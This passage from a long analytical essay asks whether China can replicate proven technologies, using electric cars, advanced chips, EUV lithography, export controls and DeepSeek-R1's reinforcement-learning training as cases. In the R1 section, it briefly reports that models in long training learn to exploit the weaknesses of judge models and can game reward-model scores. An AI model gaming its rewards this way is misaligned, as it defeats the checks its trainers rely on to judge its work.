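The largest figure depends on the assumption that outside suppliers earn a typical margin of 22%, which BYD keeps when it makes a part itself. Rhodium found that BYD's buildings and machines cost it less per car than Tesla's, so owning so many parts factories doesn't seem to cancel out the saving. BYD's workers are less productive by the usual measure, revenue per employee. Tesla earns six to seven times as much per employee, partly because it leaves more of the manufacturing to others.

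BYD used its advantage to cut prices. Between late 2022 and late 2025, the price of the Seal in China fell from about $30,200 to $24,200, while that of the Model 3 barely changed. Chinese companies also sell at low prices abroad. China's exports of electric cars doubled to more than 2.5 million in 2025, according to the IEA's *Close to 30% of cars sold this year*. Outside China, Europe and the United States, 55% of the electric cars sold that year came from China, up from less than 5% five years earlier. However, more than a million of the cars exported over 18 months had yet to show up in foreign sales figures, which suggests that unsold cars were piling up in some countries.

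### What the state paid for

CSIS estimates that China spent $230.9 billion supporting electric vehicles from 2009 to 2023. Most of this was rebates for buyers and exemptions from a 10% sales tax. The rest paid for chargers, research and vehicles for public bodies. Support per vehicle fell from $13,860 in 2018 to just under $4,800 in 2023.

The total depends heavily on how one values the tax exemption. With the Chinese tax authority's figure, the 2023 estimate would drop from $45.3 billion to $22.9 billion. But CSIS leaves out cheap land, electricity and credit, investments by local governments, and subsidies to battery makers. CATL alone reported $809 million in subsidies in 2023, more than ten times as much as in 2018.

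Scott Kennedy, who wrote the CSIS analysis, thinks that 15 years of support fundamentally changed the competition. He points out that China had about 200 makers of electric vehicles, very few of them profitable, and that companies in a normal market would have invested more carefully. The support explains the size of the industry well, but it doesn't explain why BYD succeeded and most of the others didn't, since many companies were eligible for the rebates and tax exemptions.

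The size of direct grants doesn't match companies' success very well either. In 2024 the state-owned SAIC received $730 million, while Geely got $113 million and the fast-growing start-up Leapmotor only $24 million. BYD received the most, $1.4 billion, but it also sold by far the most electric cars of the four. The combustion era is an even better comparison, because high tariffs and limits on new competitors protected state-owned carmakers for decades, yet they used that time to build cars for foreign brands such as Volkswagen.

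Rhodium attributes roughly 5% of BYD's cost advantage over Tesla to subsidies, although the grants and cheap loans in its breakdown come to a little over 6%. Neither percentage measures what the state contributed to the industry, because comparing two companies in China leaves out everything that helped both, including subsidies for buyers and the battery suppliers that grew up to serve the market. Support for batteries was also more selective than support for cars, because the approved list kept foreign competitors out. Xing, Liu and Zhang argue that neither policy nor competition would have been enough alone, which fits this evidence better than crediting only one of them.

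### The price war

Competition has since become so fierce that the industry makes little profit despite its success. Chinese carmakers and their suppliers, including those in the combustion business, kept 4.3% of their revenue as profit in 2024 and 3.3% in the first nine months of 2026. In September 2026 the margin was only 1.4%, the lowest on record for a single month, according to Yicai Global's *Profits Still Under Pressure in China's Auto Industry Amid Price Wars* (2026). Cui Dongshu, who heads the China Passenger Car Association, considers the price war the root cause, though he also mentions weak demand and expensive materials.

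Even BYD's sales in China fell by almost 60% after the government reduced incentives for electric cars, and it dropped to fourth place before regaining the lead by August (Кардо, *BYD за 9 месяцев*, 2026). Growth abroad helped it recover (Caixin, *海外业务带动比亚迪业绩回暖 三季度营收和净利润均恢复增长*, 2026). Third-quarter profit rose by 28% to about 10 billion yuan, though analysts had expected more than 12 billion (trend, *BYD steigert Quartalsgewinn um 28 Prozent*, 2026). BYD made a net profit of 22.3 billion yuan, about $3.3 billion, over the first nine months, so it has fared much better than the big solar manufacturers.

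Suppliers bear part of the cost. BYD took an average of 155 days to pay its bills in 2023 and 2024, and Leapmotor took 225, compared with about 60 for Tesla. The delays work like an interest-free loan from suppliers, which could otherwise spend the money on research and better machines. Beijing has begun to crack down on the delays, but slowly.

### Copying a proven path or choosing a new one

Yao cited electric cars as something that others discovered and China then replicated and improved. This description fits many Chinese electric carmakers. NIO, one of the best-known Chinese start-ups, was founded in 2014, two years after Tesla began delivering its Model S, and Xiaomi entered the market later. The main battery technologies also came from abroad.

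Yao's account doesn't describe the decision that gave these companies their chance. When the Chinese government began backing electric cars in 2001, Tesla didn't exist and nobody had built a profitable mass market for them. Wan proposed electric cars because China was so far behind in combustion engines, even though it had a proven path to follow there. Lee's catch-up paradox, that followers need a path of their own to get ahead, fits this history better.

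The two attempts differed in more than technology. By the time electric cars took off, China was richer and had many more engineers, and its carmakers had already learned much from making combustion cars. They might eventually have caught up there too. But the same companies overtook their foreign rivals only after the technology changed. Volkswagen has since started learning from Chinese carmakers. It bought almost 5% of the Chinese electric carmaker Xpeng for $700 million, and since 2021 it has moved an unprecedented share of its research to Hefei, China.

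The electric-car case therefore only modestly supports Yao's confidence about replication, and it counts against his worry that people in China avoid unproven ideas, since the state made a large bet on electric cars and stood by it for two decades. Chinese AI developers mostly use the same methods as their American rivals, so the Americans' experience is still an advantage. A new method could make some of that experience obsolete, as batteries did to experience with engines, but Chinese companies would have to commit to it before anyone had shown that it worked.

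## Advanced chips, where a known path has not been enough

Advanced chips are a harder test of Yao's claim than solar panels or electric cars. Chinese manufacturers are still years behind, even though the general method for making the chips is public, the Chinese state has backed the industry for decades, and Chinese AI developers want more chips than they can get.

TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, working from other companies' designs. SMIC, founded in Shanghai in 2000, also makes chips to other companies' designs and is mainland China's most advanced chip manufacturer. The industry names each generation of chips after a length in nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre). The names no longer match any real dimension, but a lower number means smaller transistors, which let a chip do more calculations with less electricity.

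| Generation | TSMC: volume production | SMIC: first known chips | Lag | How SMIC's version fared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | 2011 | 2015 | 4 years | Less than a tenth of SMIC's chip sales in 2017 |
| 16/14 nm | 2015 | 2019 | 4 years | About 1% of sales in its first quarter |
| 7 nm | 2018 | 2021 | 3 years | First large phone orders in 2023 |
| 5 nm | 2020 | 2025 | 5 years | Less dense than TSMC's version |

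A company can make its first advanced chip long before production becomes profitable. SMIC's first known 7 nm product was a small chip for mining bitcoin, and the company took another two years to supply chips for a major Huawei phone. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that production of Huawei's AI chips had only just become profitable. That was almost seven years after TSMC began making 7 nm chips in volume, although AI chips are harder to make than the phone chips TSMC started with.

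### Why yield matters so much

Manufacturers make many chips at once on a round silicon wafer, and yield is the share of them that work. The Financial Times put the yield of Huawei's AI chips at close to 40%, up from about 20% a year earlier. A simple formula shows how yield depends on the size of the chip:

yield = e^(−A × D)

A is the chip's area in square centimetres, D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre, and e is about 2.718. Suppose one factory has 0.1 defects per square centimetre and another has 0.3. For a phone chip of one square centimetre, their yields are 90% and 74%, so the second factory can still do business. For an AI chip of six square centimetres, the yields are 55% and 17%. A standard wafer has room for about 90 chips of that size, so the first factory gets 49 working chips per wafer and the second gets 15. If processing a wafer costs $15,000, each working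 chip costs about $300 at the first factory and $1,000 at the second.

Manufacturers salvage some faulty chips by switching off the broken parts. But raising the yield is slow, because a wafer goes through hundreds of steps over several months and engineers have to find which steps caused the defects. A company learns more as it processes more wafers, so TSMC's large orders also help it stay ahead.

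### Printing with extreme ultraviolet light

The most difficult machines in a chip factory are those for lithography, which project circuit patterns onto the wafer. Finer patterns generally need light with a shorter wavelength. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines for advanced chips use a wavelength of 193 nm, while extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm. An EUV machine works as follows:

1. A laser hits droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second and turns them into plasma at about 200,000 degrees Celsius, which gives off EUV light.
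2. A curved mirror collects the light. Air and glass would absorb it, so the whole process takes place in a vacuum, with mirrors instead of lenses.
3. The light bounces off a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip.
4. More mirrors shrink the pattern and project it onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating, while the mask and wafer move in step with extreme precision.
5. Chemicals develop the coating like a photograph, and other machines etch the pattern into the material below. The factory then starts on the next layer.

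Even the best mirrors reflect only about 70% of the light, so less than 3% remains after ten of them. The light source therefore has to be very powerful.

Manufacturers can also print fine patterns with DUV machines by exposing the same layer several times. TSMC made its first 7 nm chips this way, so SMIC was using a proven method when it did the same. At 5 nm, TSMC relied on EUV, and SMIC had to push the older method further than TSMC ever had. The extra steps raise costs and lower yield, as ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, explained in an interview reported by the Chinese technology site 快科技 in *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远！ASML CEO富凯：还要追赶10至15年* (2026).

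The Dutch company ASML is the only one that sells EUV chipmaking machines. Much of the early research took place in American national laboratories with money from Intel, and ASML joined the effort in 1999. Its Japanese rivals Nikon and Canon eventually gave up on EUV. Intel, Samsung and TSMC bought ASML shares in 2012 to help pay for development, and ASML bought the light-source maker Cymer in 2013. The German companies Zeiss and Trumpf make the mirrors and lasers, respectively. Each machine costs around $250 million, but ASML delivered only 44 in 2025 and expects to deliver about 65 in 2026. A second supplier would have to spend billions before it could compete for a few dozen sales a year.

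A newcomer can learn from patents and papers what the parts do, but not how to polish a mirror for months without spoiling it, or what to adjust when the pattern drifts after a week of continuous use. Suppliers hold much of this tacit knowledge, so even ASML doesn't have all of it. ASML built a working prototype in 2001, but the first commercial chips made with EUV appeared only in 2019, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). This took 18 years even though ASML's engineers had full access to the company's own patents.

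### China's own machines

In the same investigation, Reuters reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen completed a prototype EUV machine in early 2025. Former ASML engineers built it by reverse-engineering the company's machines. Some of them worked under false names. They used parts from older ASML equipment and restricted components from Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates take components apart and put them back together while cameras film their desks. People close to the project told Reuters that the work would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans.

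The prototype fills almost an entire factory floor. By December 2025 it had produced EUV light but had not made a working chip, mainly because the team struggled to get mirrors as good as those from Zeiss. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. In July 2026 Reuters still considered the machine years away from production.

In October 2026 Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up, presented a 15-watt EUV light source, which Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, describes as three to five years from mass production. ASML was already using 250-watt sources in 2018, according to *Kínai EUV fényforrás prototípust mutattak be* (HardverFokusz.hu, 2026). Exposing a wafer at 15 watts would take almost 17 times as long as at 250. Experts doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within a decade,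 according to *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026). One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University in Seoul, said that China had announced a less advanced lithography machine a few years earlier, and that he had yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production.

These forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because making a first working chip is much easier than building a machine that runs reliably all year. In Mansfield's survey, imitators took on average 70% as long as the original inventor. If that also held for the path from prototype to commercial chips, which took ASML 18 years, China would need about 13 years and its EUV machines would be in commercial use around 2038. This rough estimate suggests that success by 2030 would be exceptionally fast.

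China is further along with DUV. Aishengna, a state-owned company in Shanghai, has begun producing immersion DUV machines, which print finer patterns by putting a layer of water between lens and wafer. It plans to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to Potkin, in *Exclusive-China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says*. The machines still need testing and are far from matching ASML's. They may also rely on foreign parts. Aishengna has absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng, a start-up with links to Huawei. The leading machine from Huawei's network of suppliers uses lenses that Zeiss sells only to ASML, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*.

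### What Washington allows and Beijing lets in

In 2018, the United States began pressing the Netherlands to block sales of EUV machines to China, and ASML has never sold one there. Since 2022, the United States has also restricted exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and Dutch rules restrict exports of some of the better DUV machines. Chinese factories can still buy older DUV models, based on a design from 2015. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*).

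In January 2026, the United States relaxed its policy on exporting finished AI chips to China. It had refused almost all applications to sell Nvidia's H200 there, but now decides case by case. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires that exports to China not delay orders from American customers, that shipments of a chip to China not exceed half of its American sales, and that an independent laboratory in the United States test the chips. The new policy covers chips that score less than 21,000 on a scale that multiplies trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. The H200 scores about 15,800, while the B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, scores about 36,000 and therefore remains barred.

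Since then, the Chinese government has kept out more H200s than the US government has. Washington cleared ByteDance and Tencent to buy up to 100,000 each, but by August they had received only about 10,000 each, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). To support Chinese chipmakers, Beijing wanted the two companies to keep the chips outside the mainland. In November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed products from the H200's generation to China in the previous quarter, but has since stopped shipping them and has not explained why.

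The American rules may soon become stricter again. On 8 December 2026 a senior House Republican released the text of an annual defence bill, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). The bill would ban exports of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months, require licences for using AI chips remotely, and make companies track their chips to prevent smuggling. It includes a softened version of the MATCH Act, which would push American allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment. Congress had not yet voted on the bill.

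### Huawei against Nvidia

Huawei designs Ascend, China's leading line of AI chips. Based on Huawei's and Nvidia's specifications, the Ascend 950, which Huawei planned for 2026, would score about 8,000 on the performance scale used in US export controls. That is about half the score of Nvidia's H200 and less than a quarter that of its B200.

Huawei also produces far fewer chips than Nvidia. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Somala and Bye (2026) consider both chip quality and quantity and conclude that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia. They expect Huawei's chips to improve substantially by 2030 but think the company is unlikely to catch up, because export controls limit the most important ways to increase production and performance.

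Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by connecting very large numbers of them. This can work for AI developers with enough electricity and good software, but it requires even more chips, and Huawei can't make enough. In September 2026, it brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by nine months, but admitted that supply could not keep up (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

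ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports a claim by Huawei executive Eric Xu that the company already sells more AI chips in China than Nvidia does. It also notes that Huawei itself finds it hard to collect reliable figures on Nvidia's share. Even if Xu is right, the sales lead is little evidence of the quality of Huawei's chips, because the US and Chinese governments have kept most of Nvidia's chips out of China.

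### Embargo or difficulty

The embargo can't be the only reason for SMIC's delay, because the company was already about four years behind at 28 nm and 14 nm before Washington restricted its suppliers in December 2020. Older export rules had delayed some purchases, but SMIC could buy most of the machines TSMC used for these chips. It also hired Liang Mong-song, a former senior research director at TSMC, as joint chief executive in 2017. Companies with full access to equipment have struggled as well. Intel's 10 nm generation reached large-scale production about three years late, and the American manufacturer GlobalFoundries gave up on 7 nm in 2018.

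The embargo matters more for newer generations. SMIC's lag grew from three years at 7 nm to five at 5 nm, when TSMC switched to EUV machines, which SMIC could not buy. Fouquet now estimates that China is 10 to 15 years behind in advanced chip technology because it lacks EUV. His estimate is much longer than the lag in the table, and he has a commercial interest in convincing governments that ASML's exports are harmless. But the table only covers when each company made its first chips, and the gap in efficient mass production is certainly larger.

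Jet engines are a useful comparison, because Western governments have largely allowed companies to sell them to China. COMAC, a state-owned aircraft maker, launched its C919 airliner program in 2008, and the plane began carrying passengers in 2023. It flies on engines from CFM International, a joint venture between America's GE and France's Safran. COMAC could buy these engines except for several weeks in 2025, when the US government suspended exports. The planned Chinese alternative, the CJ-1000A, was still in testing when the C919 entered service. Like EUV machines, jet engines depend on know-how that their makers don't publish, such as how to make turbine blades that survive in gas hotter than the blades' melting point.

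The comparison is imperfect because the United States restricts the technology for making engines even when it allows engine sales. COMAC also had little reason to put an unproven Chinese engine on a new airliner when it could buy a good foreign one. Still, the C919 shows that a well-funded follower can remain dependent on foreign suppliers for 15 years without an embargo on the product itself.

### Do export controls speed up China's progress?

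For a long time, Chinese chipmakers were as reluctant to try local lithography machines as COMAC was to try a local engine. ASML has held close to 100% of the Chinese lithography market for almost 30 years, its CEO, Fouquet, said, according to 快科技's *ASML CEO富凯：我们注重商业信誉！彻查全球314台EUV光刻机后无一台在中国大陆* (2026). A faulty machine can ruin thousands of expensive wafers, so chipmakers had good reason to keep buying from ASML, and Chinese suppliers got little practice.

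Export controls changed this by giving Chinese suppliers customers who needed them. Those customers can test the machines in real factories and help improve them, much as China's approved list once secured orders for its battery makers. The timing fits this argument. China launched its aggressive recruitment of foreign-based chip experts in 2019, a year after Washington began trying to block EUV exports, and Aishengna dates from 2023. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has warned that the MATCH Act would speed up the development of Chinese competitors. He may still be right even though ASML would lose sales under the act.

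However, China was trying to become self-sufficient in chips long before the controls. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, its best-known lithography company, dates from 2002, and the government set up a large national chip fund in 2014. Beijing's reluctance to allow H200 imports also suggests that it would keep protecting its chipmakers even if Washington lifted all restrictions. Selling China more chips might therefore not make it less determined to produce its own.

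The most direct evidence comes from three people who spoke to Reuters about the Shenzhen project. They said export restrictions had slowed China's progress towards self-sufficiency for years and constrained Huawei's production of advanced chips. They are anonymous, but they knew the work closely and had no obvious reason to defend American policy.

The export controls have probably made China try harder while reducing what it can produce for now. Supporters and critics of the controls are often arguing about different time periods. By the late 2030s, China may have a stronger chipmaking equipment industry than it would have built without the controls. But the controls will leave a Chinese company training a model in 2027 with fewer good chips.

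## DeepSeek-R1 and the race to reproduce reasoning models

Chinese AI developers can't buy the best chips, but they can read what their rivals publish and study their products. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a "reasoning model" trained to work through a problem in many written steps before answering. OpenAI kept its training method secret. In January 2025 the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI presented their own reasoning models, R1 and Kimi k1.5, which matched o1 on several difficult tests. This is the cleanest test of Yao's claim in AI, because the breakthrough has a clear date and both followers explained how they had trained their models.

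### What OpenAI revealed and what it hid

OpenAI described its general approach to training o1 in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). It used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries something and becomes more likely to do it again if it succeeds and receives a reward. OpenAI applied this to the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working on a problem. Charts showed that o1's accuracy rose steadily with more training and more time to think.

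Competitors could see from o1's scores that the approach was worth a great deal of effort. On the 2024 AIME, a maths exam for strong American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems on average with one attempt at each, while OpenAI's previous leading model, GPT-4o, solved about 12%.

OpenAI did not disclose the algorithm, the training problems, how it calculated rewards, or the size of the model. It also showed users a summary of o1's chain of thought instead of the raw version, citing "competitive advantage" as one reason. This made it harder for competitors to use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. But the post included several examples of reasoning by o1-preview, an early version, so competitors could see roughly what they were aiming for.

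Some of the clues were ambiguous. For its best AIME result, o1 wrote 1,000 answers to each problem, and a "learned scoring function" ranked them. An outsider could easily have concluded from this that training a reasoning model required a second model to judge its work, or a systematic search through possible steps.

On the day OpenAI announced o1, the software developer Simon Willison wrote in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* that it could be seen as an extension of a well-known trick, asking a model to think step by step. He traced the trick to a paper from May 2022. OpenAI added evidence that a company could train this behaviour into a model on a large scale and that the gains were very large.

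### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek released a first version, R1-Lite-Preview, within ten weeks, on 20 November 2024. DeepSeek (2024) said it performed as well as o1-preview on two maths tests. Unlike OpenAI, DeepSeek let users read the model's reasoning. A forum post from the same day, *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights*, judged the model weaker than o1-preview on other tasks. Its writer had thought that Chinese companies were at least a year behind and no longer knew what to think.

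The full R1 followed on 20 January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes its training in detail. The training started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had learned to predict text from 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The base model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, which makes it much cheaper to train and run.

DeepSeek then gave this model problems in maths, coding, science and logic that a computer could mark. A program compared the model's final maths answers with the correct ones and ran tests on its code. The model earned one reward for a right answer and another for putting its reasoning between the required markers. DeepSeek gave it no worked examples beforehand and did not grade the individual steps. DeepSeek also avoided using another model as a judge, because it had found that a model in long training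 learns to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

The result was R1-Zero, whose accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Its answers grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternative solutions. After about 8,000 steps, it began to use the word "wait" much more often when reconsidering an answer.

R1-Zero was a poor product, however. It was hard to read, sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same answer, and was weak at writing and general questions. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model and added several stages:

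1. DeepSeek collected thousands of examples of clear, conversational reasoning and trained the base model on them. Most of this material came from R1-Zero's own correct solutions. People rewrote some of them, V3 rewrote others in the same style, and people checked the results.
2. The model went through reinforcement learning again, now with an extra reward for sticking to one language.
3. DeepSeek had this model write several solutions to each of a large set of problems and kept about 600,000 correct ones. It added about 200,000 examples of other work, such as writing and translation, and trained the base model on the whole collection.
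4. In a last round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek mixed problems that a computer could mark with general requests. Models trained on examples of good and bad answers scored the replies to these requests for helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek used these scores only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because with more steps the model might learn to game them.

These four stages raised R1's AIME score only two points above R1-Zero's, to 79.8%, so the large jump in mathematical reasoning came from R1-Zero's simpler training. The first stage lowered the score to 59%, and the later stages recovered the loss. R1 did become much better than R1-Zero at competitive programming and general requests. Its score on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of a reference model, rose from 24.7% to 87.6%.

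### Comparing answers with each other

DeepSeek's algorithm is called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and each answer gets an advantage, which measures how much better or worse it did than the others:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model writes eight answers. Two are right and earn a reward of 1, and the other six earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely, while limiting how much the model can change at once.

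The model learns most from rare results. If seven of the eight answers are right, each right answer gets only about +0.38, while the wrong one gets −2.65. If all eight are right or all are wrong, the model has no difference to learn from. So the training problems have to be hard enough that the model sometimes fails but easy enough that it sometimes succeeds.

R1 needed a strong base model because its training method can only reinforce correct answers that the base model already produces occasionally. DeepSeek had the model write 16 answers to each problem. At the initial success rate of 15.6%, a group of 16 contains at least one right answer about 93% of the time, assuming all problems are equally hard. For a weaker model that succeeds only 1% of the time, the figure is about 15%, and most of the computing is wasted.

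PPO, the older standard algorithm, uses a second model to predict how well an answer will turn out. This model is usually about as large as the one being trained, so GRPO saves a lot of memory and compute by doing without it. But when Guo and colleagues compared the two on a smaller model, PPO came close to GRPO after careful tuning. GRPO made R1 easier and cheaper to train, but DeepSeek could probably have trained R1 without it.

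Moonshot independently reached a similar solution. *Kimi k1.5* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025) also compared each answer with the average for its group, without using a second model to predict results, searching systematically or scoring individual steps. OpenAI had not said in its announcement that such a simple approach would be enough, so DeepSeek and Moonshot each had to find this out.

### How close R1 came to o1

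Guo and colleagues compared R1 with the version of o1 that OpenAI released on 17 December 2024. Both models are now obsolete, but their scores show how close DeepSeek was to catching up in January 2025.

| Test | Subject | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition maths | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| Codeforces | Programming contests (rating) | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software | 49.2% | 48.9% |
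| GPQA Diamond | Advanced science | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Aider-Polyglot | Editing code in several languages | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 30.1% | 47.0% |

R1 was level with o1 in maths and programming contests, where a computer can easily check the answers, but well behind in factual knowledge. Kimi k1.5 scored 77.5% on the AIME, compared with 74.4% for o1 in OpenAI's September announcement.

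The comparison has some weaknesses. DeepSeek had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China, so it took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports. The AIME problems were also online before V3's training data ended in July 2024. DeepSeek removed texts that matched test questions word for word, but it acknowledged that this method does not catch paraphrases.

R1 arrived a little over four months after OpenAI announced o1, and five weeks after the version of o1 in the table. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so the real gap was longer. Even so, Yao was right that Chinese teams can work out such a method within months. R1 is weaker support for the second half of his claim, because although it was cheaper than o1 and open-weight, it was no better overall.

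### What the published costs cover

DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on the H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 chip made for the Chinese market. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that the full training of V3 took 2.788 million chip hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that comes to $5.576 million, almost all of it for pretraining.

The cost of R1 became public in September 2025, when Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. At the same rental price, DeepSeek spent $202,000 on R1-Zero, $10,000 on creating training examples and $82,000 on R1. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* notes that this total of $294,000 comes on top of the cost of V3. V3 and R1 together cost about $5.9 million, and only 5% of that went to reasoning.

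These figures cover the successful training runs. DeepSeek says the V3 figure excludes earlier research and tests of architectures, algorithms and data. The R1 figure excludes preparatory experiments with a smaller model on Nvidia's older A100 chips. Neither includes salaries, and both use a rental price in place of what DeepSeek paid for chips and data centres. Outside estimates for V3 range from tens of millions of dollars to several hundred million, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*.

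Comparing $294,000 with the cost of a complete American model is therefore misleading. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* mentions the figure alongside a 2023 statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that training foundation models had cost "much more" than $100 million. DeepSeek's foundation model is V3, so Altman's figure should be compared with V3's cost, and even that cost excludes the experiments.

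Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek's R1, including its base model, took about a tenth as much compute as training OpenAI's o1. It calls the o1 figure speculative because the figure is based on the assumptions that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and needed little extra compute to teach it to reason. Epoch AI also considers many claims about R1's low cost overstated.

Nobody can calculate Mansfield's ratio of imitation to innovation costs for R1, because neither OpenAI nor DeepSeek has published its research spending. But the published costs show that adding reasoning was cheap for a company that already had a good base model and knew what to do.

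### How much it helps to know that something works

Epoch AI compares such cases to the four-minute mile. Roger Bannister was the first to run a mile in under four minutes, in May 1954, and John Landy beat his time 46 days later. In AI, a breakthrough by one company can convince others that the goal is within reach and worth the money. But this effect may have limits, since Landy was already close before Bannister's run, having finished the mile in about 4:02 several times.

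Something similar happened in biology. In late 2020 Google DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts proteins' three-dimensional shapes far more accurately than earlier methods. According to Epoch AI, a small team of academics came close to reproducing it within seven months with a system called RoseTTAFold. The team knew the broad outline of AlphaFold 2's design but not the exact architecture or how DeepMind had trained it. Those details became public only on 15 July 2021, the same day as the RoseTTAFold paper.

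RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold used about half as much compute, though AlphaFold 2 probably still used its compute more efficiently. RoseTTAFold's developers knew that the problem was solvable and had a rough description of the solution, which was enough to get a good result but not to match AlphaFold 2.

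GPT-4 took longer to match, although its existence was equally good proof that such a model could be built. OpenAI released it in March 2023 without disclosing its size, training data or method. DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months later and was roughly level with the improved GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released about seven and a half months earlier, in May 2024. DeepSeek therefore needed at most 21 months to match the original GPT-4.

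Even with this uncertainty, the amount of work left is a more likely explanation for the difference than what OpenAI had revealed. DeepSeek had to build a powerful base model to match GPT-4, which took an enormous body of text, thousands of chips and the skill to use them efficiently. It could then start from such a model and match o1 with a comparatively short period of further training. The main run for R1-Zero took a little over eight days on 512 chips.

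Epoch AI also repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement. The rumour is plausible because Anthropic already had strong models, plenty of compute and experienced researchers, so it may have needed little more than to know that the approach worked.

Knowing that a model like o1 was possible probably helped DeepSeek mainly by showing it where to concentrate its effort. That knowledge was not enough on its own, since every AI company learned about o1 on the same day and few could match it within four months. It was most useful to companies that already had everything else they needed to build such a model.

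### Was DeepSeek already on the same path?

DeepSeek published GRPO in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI announced o1, and used it to improve a small maths model. Guo and colleagues credit their teammate Junxiao Song with proposing the algorithm and introducing rule-based rewards for maths. The algorithm and these rewards became the core of R1's training. DeepSeek released R1-Lite-Preview ten weeks after the o1 announcement, which would have been a remarkably short time to start from nothing. DeepSeek has not published a timeline of its experiments, but it was evidently close to the right method before OpenAI announced o1.

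R1's base model, V3, also contained original work that saved computing resources, which matters a great deal to a company with limited hardware. DeepSeek had developed Multi-head Latent Attention, which reduces memory use by compressing what a model stores about earlier text. V3 was also the first demonstration that much of an extremely large model's training could run on less precise 8-bit numbers. Its engineers scheduled the work so that chips kept calculating during most of the delays from sending data between them.

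Other researchers also learned from R1-Zero something that OpenAI had kept to itself, that a model can learn long and effective reasoning from rewards for correct answers, without worked examples. Guo and colleagues concluded that the essential ingredients are hard questions, a reliable way to check the answers, and enough compute. Anyone with a good base model could now try this method without repeating DeepSeek's experiments.

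Still, OpenAI was the first to show how far the approach could go. DeepSeek's maths model had not produced anything like o1, and Du and colleagues cite OpenAI for the idea of training a chain of thought with reinforcement learning. V3 may also have learned indirectly from OpenAI's earlier models, because its training data included web pages with a significant number of answers written by those models. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately add such text in the final phase of pretraining. These answers can hardly explain R1's success, since every developer that trains on recent web pages picks up some of them.

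DeepSeek was therefore a follower in the race to build reasoning models, but it used largely its own methods, much like the successful latecomers in Lee's study. OpenAI's announcement probably persuaded it to put more effort into an approach it was already developing.

DeepSeek's achievement is therefore better evidence that Chinese AI research is strong than that imitation is effective. Yao's claim holds up in this case, but mainly because DeepSeek had already done much of the necessary research. DeepSeek also made public most of what it had learned, and Epoch AI notes that companies with more compute can copy such innovations as easily as DeepSeek can copy theirs.

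## Kimi K3 and the size of the gap in 2026

Eighteen months after R1, another Chinese model came close to the best American ones. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as DeepSeek-V3. According to scaling01, it was by far the largest open-weight model at the time.

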